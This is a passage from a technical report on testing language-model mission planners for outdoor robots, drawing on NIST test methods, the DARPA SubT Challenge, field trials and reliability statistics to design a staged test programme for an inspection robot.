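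The 2022 edition of NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* describes repeating each test by itself, then combining tests to make them harder. Evaluators could first ask a planner to inspect a visible tower, then to look for a tower missing from the map, and finally to look for the missing tower with a road blocked.

The methods do not test whether a robot understands an instruction, because the operator already knows what to do. Repeating one instruction 30 times would mainly test consistency, so the team should vary the wording and the condition of the tower between runs. It should also score whole missions, since a mission that needs five independent skills, each 80% reliable, would succeed only about 33% of the time.

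### Missions at unfamiliar sites

The Subterranean (SubT) Challenge is a useful precedent for testing robots at sites their developers have not seen. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this competition from 2019 to 2021. Robots searched underground courses for objects, and the final course combined tunnels, urban spaces and caves.

DARPA's *SubT Qualification Guide* required teams to demonstrate safety measures and baseline performance before each event. The *SubT Finals Artifacts Specification* described ten kinds of object in advance, including a rope and a cube. A robot team scored a point for correctly identifying an object and locating it to within five metres. DARPA allowed only its own trained and authorised staff to enter a course before, during and after a run. The *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave the Chief Judge the final say on rules and scoring.

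According to DARPA's *Operations Guide*, teams in the final had two 30-minute preliminary runs and one 60-minute prize run, and only the prize run counted towards the final ranking. Two teams tied for first place with 23 points, and a tie-breaker decided the winner. One run is enough to award a prize, but not to estimate how often a robot would succeed.

DARPA also held a virtual competition with similar rules. Its simulator included poor communications, degraded sensing and obstructed terrain. But the virtual teams developed software for simulated robots while the other teams built physical ones, so the two sets of scores would not provide a matched comparison.

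Every SubT team had the same mission, to find objects on a published list, and a human supervisor could direct the robots. In a test for language-model planners, the organisers would have to keep the instructions secret as well as the courses, or teams could prepare for them. The organisers could still publish the scoring rules in advance. For its current Triage Challenge, DARPA (2026) intends to release draft rules at least nine months before each event, which should give teams time to point out unclear ones.

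In DFKI's field tests, Planthaber and colleagues had to retune most of the parameters in their perception and control software for the new environment, which complicates freezing the software before visiting a new site. They expect real space missions to need the same retuning. An outdoor team could allow two hours for setup at each site, record every change, and then freeze the software for all missions there. The team should leave the planner's prompt unchanged during setup. Its reliability claim would apply only to robots that receive the same setup.

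Planthaber and colleagues also recommend testing the complete hardware before travelling. At one analogue site, they found that their robot's arm could not compensate for the tilt of the ground when picking up objects. They call the problem obvious in hindsight, but nobody had noticed it before the trip.

DFKI chose its sites because they resemble the Moon or Mars, including in the shape and firmness of the ground. A site for language missions also has to contain the things users will ask about and similar objects that could confuse the planner. The DFKI paper does not give a criterion for passing or failure rates. DFKI's robots mostly used classical AI, and a human operator made the complex decisions, so the tests were not designed to show how well a robot interprets an instruction.

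### Outside testers and long service

NIST refines its test methods in robot competitions and validates them in exercises at training facilities for emergency responders. An outside team could test a language-model planner in a similar way. For example, a site's maintenance staff could receive the robot, its manual and a day of training. They would write their own missions and decide when to take over. Having to phone the developers during a mission would count as help.

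If the success rate drops sharply, the earlier results may have depended on the developers' knowledge, such as where to place relay radios or how to word a request. The developers can add this knowledge to the manual, but the outside team then needs to repeat the trial with new missions.

Even a successful outside trial may last only a few weeks. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023) measures a robot's endurance and reliability as it operates continuously on difficult but repeatable terrain. Such a test can reveal limited battery life or worn parts, but it does not reproduce months of service, in which maps go out of date and users may give vaguer instructions once they trust the robot.

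During long-term service, a supervisor remains ready to take over. The team should independently check a random sample of the robot's reports, perhaps one in ten, because a user may never notice that the robot inspected the wrong tower. Otherwise, the recorded failures will mostly be the ones that are easy to see.

### What a plan validator can rule out

A team needs 29 missions without a failure to claim 90% reliability with 95% confidence, whether or not it uses a plan validator. A validator can make the team more likely to pass this test by preventing failures. If it raises the true success rate from 95% to 99%, the chance of completing 29 missions in a row rises from 23% to 75%.

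Narrow safety claims can require fewer test missions. For example, to show that the planner cannot send the robot to a goal outside a permitted area, the team can verify that the software rejects every such goal, whatever the language model proposes, instead of running hundreds of missions to look for exceptions. The team still has to test the positioning system and the driving software separately, because a robot whose position estimate is off by 20 metres could leave the area while heading for a permitted goal.

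A rejected plan can also leave the user without a result, as happened in the SPINE-HT mission where the planner invented a navigation goal. The validator made that failure safer, but it did not make the planner more reliable.

The validator also accepts a feasible plan that serves the wrong purpose, such as inspecting the south tower when the user asked about the north one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* explains that a plan can satisfy a formal specification that misrepresents the instruction. LIMP, one of the systems it presents, lets a person inspect its interpretation of an instruction, including the objects it has selected. The person could then catch the wrong tower before the robot moves, but an evaluation should count any correction as human help.

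A planner needs feedback during the mission even if its plan was checked before departure. Ravichandran and colleagues tested SPINE-HT on six missions, with and without updates about the map and subtask results. It completed all six with the updates and none without them.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

Ravichandran and colleagues favour modular systems, in which the language model passes a plan to separate software that checks it and drives the robot. They argue that a model that turns sensor data directly into a plan can produce an unsafe plan with little indication of why. A modular system can give the model feedback on why its plan was infeasible, and it keeps well-understood functions such as obstacle avoidance. It also suits staged testing, because a team can test or replace one part at a time.

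The main objection is that information can get lost between modules. In ROAM, the vision-language model names the objects and surfaces it sees, and a separate segmentation network has to find them in the camera image. Miki and colleagues sent the robot once on each of two hikes in the Swiss Alps, 10.1 and 2.38 kilometres long. They attribute four of the five interventions they list mainly to the segmentation network and the other to a narrow gate. At one construction site, the vision-language model correctly labelled a fence as high-risk, but the segmentation network did not properly detect it and the robot walked into it.

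An end-to-end model, which maps images directly to movements, would not have to pass the word "fence" to another model. The robot might still walk into the fence, and the team would then find it harder to tell whether the model had failed to detect the fence or chosen the wrong movement.

Miki and colleagues also compared several ways of using a vision-language model to plan a path in each of 27 still images. When the model only rated the risks and a conventional path planner drew the route, 99% of the route was on safe ground. When the model wrote the route as image coordinates, only 67% to 71% of it was on safe ground, compared with 90% for a straight line to the goal. The result supports their modular design for off-the-shelf models, but it does not rule out end-to-end models trained specifically to control robots.

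Both designs need the same number of field missions to support the same reliability claim. But with an end-to-end model, the team can run fewer component tests to find faults before those missions.

### When the language model changes

The main outdoor results for SPINE and SPINE-HT come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which later models have surpassed. Outdoor trials with models released in 2026 are hard to find. The hikes in the 2026 ROAM paper used gpt-4-vision-preview, the latest model available to the researchers at the time. The Pennsylvania group's CLUE planner used GPT-5.1 for its 15 real-robot tasks, and MissionBench tested newer models only in simulation.

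A better model would probably be less likely to stop at the first damaged tower, misread a failed subtask or confuse two parking lots. It still could not restore a lost radio link or steer around a curb that is missing from its map. If the team gave it more information, such as a map of radio coverage, it might help indirectly by choosing a safer route.

In the 14 Pennsylvania ground missions, the two failures and two reported takeovers resulted from position errors, lost communications or undetected obstacles. None of the five interventions on ROAM's hikes resulted mainly from a mistake by the vision-language model. This gives little evidence that a better model would have prevented any of these nine events, but nine are too few to rule out a substantial role for the model. Even if the model caused a quarter of such events overall, a sample of nine would include none of those about 8% of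 the time. Missions with harder instructions would also give the model more opportunities to fail.

A new model can introduce mistakes too. It might take longer to answer, use the action format differently or interpret a familiar instruction in a new way. The team therefore needs rules for what to retest.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Provider updates the hosted model | Log replay and simulation; if its decisions change, treat it as a new model |
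| New language model or prompt | Simulation, injected faults, staged course and new held-out missions |
| New camera, lidar or object detector | Sensor and recognition tests, injected faults, staged course and new held-out missions |
| New robot or driving software | Driving tests without the language model, then all stages up to new held-out missions |
| New kind of site or instruction | Held-out missions of that kind |

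Replaying old logs can give an early indication of how often a new model would choose a different action. SPINE's outdoor missions averaged 8.3 queries to the language model. If a new model chose a different action for 4% of the saved inputs, and these changes were spread randomly, about 71% of missions would have no changed decisions. People could then review the changed decisions in the remaining missions. The team should not count the unchanged missions as successes for the new model, because it might answer differently the next time.

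Providers can also withdraw a hosted model. Any reliability claim based on it then expires, because nobody can run the tested system any more. A team that runs an open model on the robot can keep the exact version it tested.

### A programme for one inspection robot

Suppose a company wants to use a small wheeled robot to inspect outdoor equipment at industrial sites. It wants to claim that the robot completes at least 90% of missions without human takeover, in daylight and dry weather, within 300 metres of its base and with relay radios in place. The mission times below are based on SPINE's averages of 537 seconds in simulation and 1,126 seconds outdoors. Each fault test takes about six minutes.

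| Stage | Runs | Hours | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50 missions, 20 times each | 149 (computer time) | No unsafe plans and at least 950 successes |
| Injected faults | 20 for each of four faults, plus 20 without a fault | 10 | Safe in every run, with at least 16 recoveries from each fault |
| Staged course | 10 to 30 for each of three kinds of mission | 9 to 28 | NIST's repetition rule met for each kind |
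| Unfamiliar sites | 3 missions at each of 22 sites | 21 | At most one failure |
| Outside team | 3 missions at each of 10 new sites | 9 | At most two failures |
| Supervised service | 4 missions a day for 60 working days | 75 | At most 12 failures and no serious incident |

The 66 missions at unfamiliar sites provide the main evidence for the claim. With the intra-site correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, they are equivalent to about 47 independent missions, just above the 46 needed if the team allows one failure. A robot with a true success rate of 98% would have roughly a 62% chance of passing.

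The outside team's 30 missions are too few to establish a 90% success rate by themselves, but they can reveal a large drop in reliability. If the missions were independent, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would have about a 4% chance of passing. The 240 service missions would support the 90% claim for the site where they take place, even with a correlation of 0.2 between missions on the same day.

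In total, the robot would complete 466 to 526 runs and operate for about 125 to 143 hours. The company would also have to prepare 32 unfamiliar sites. If setting up the radios and placing objects took a day at each site, preparation would take longer than the 30 hours of driving there.

If the company then changed the language model, it would need another 22 unfamiliar sites to support the same claim. With 60 suitable sites within reach, it could repeat the test only once.
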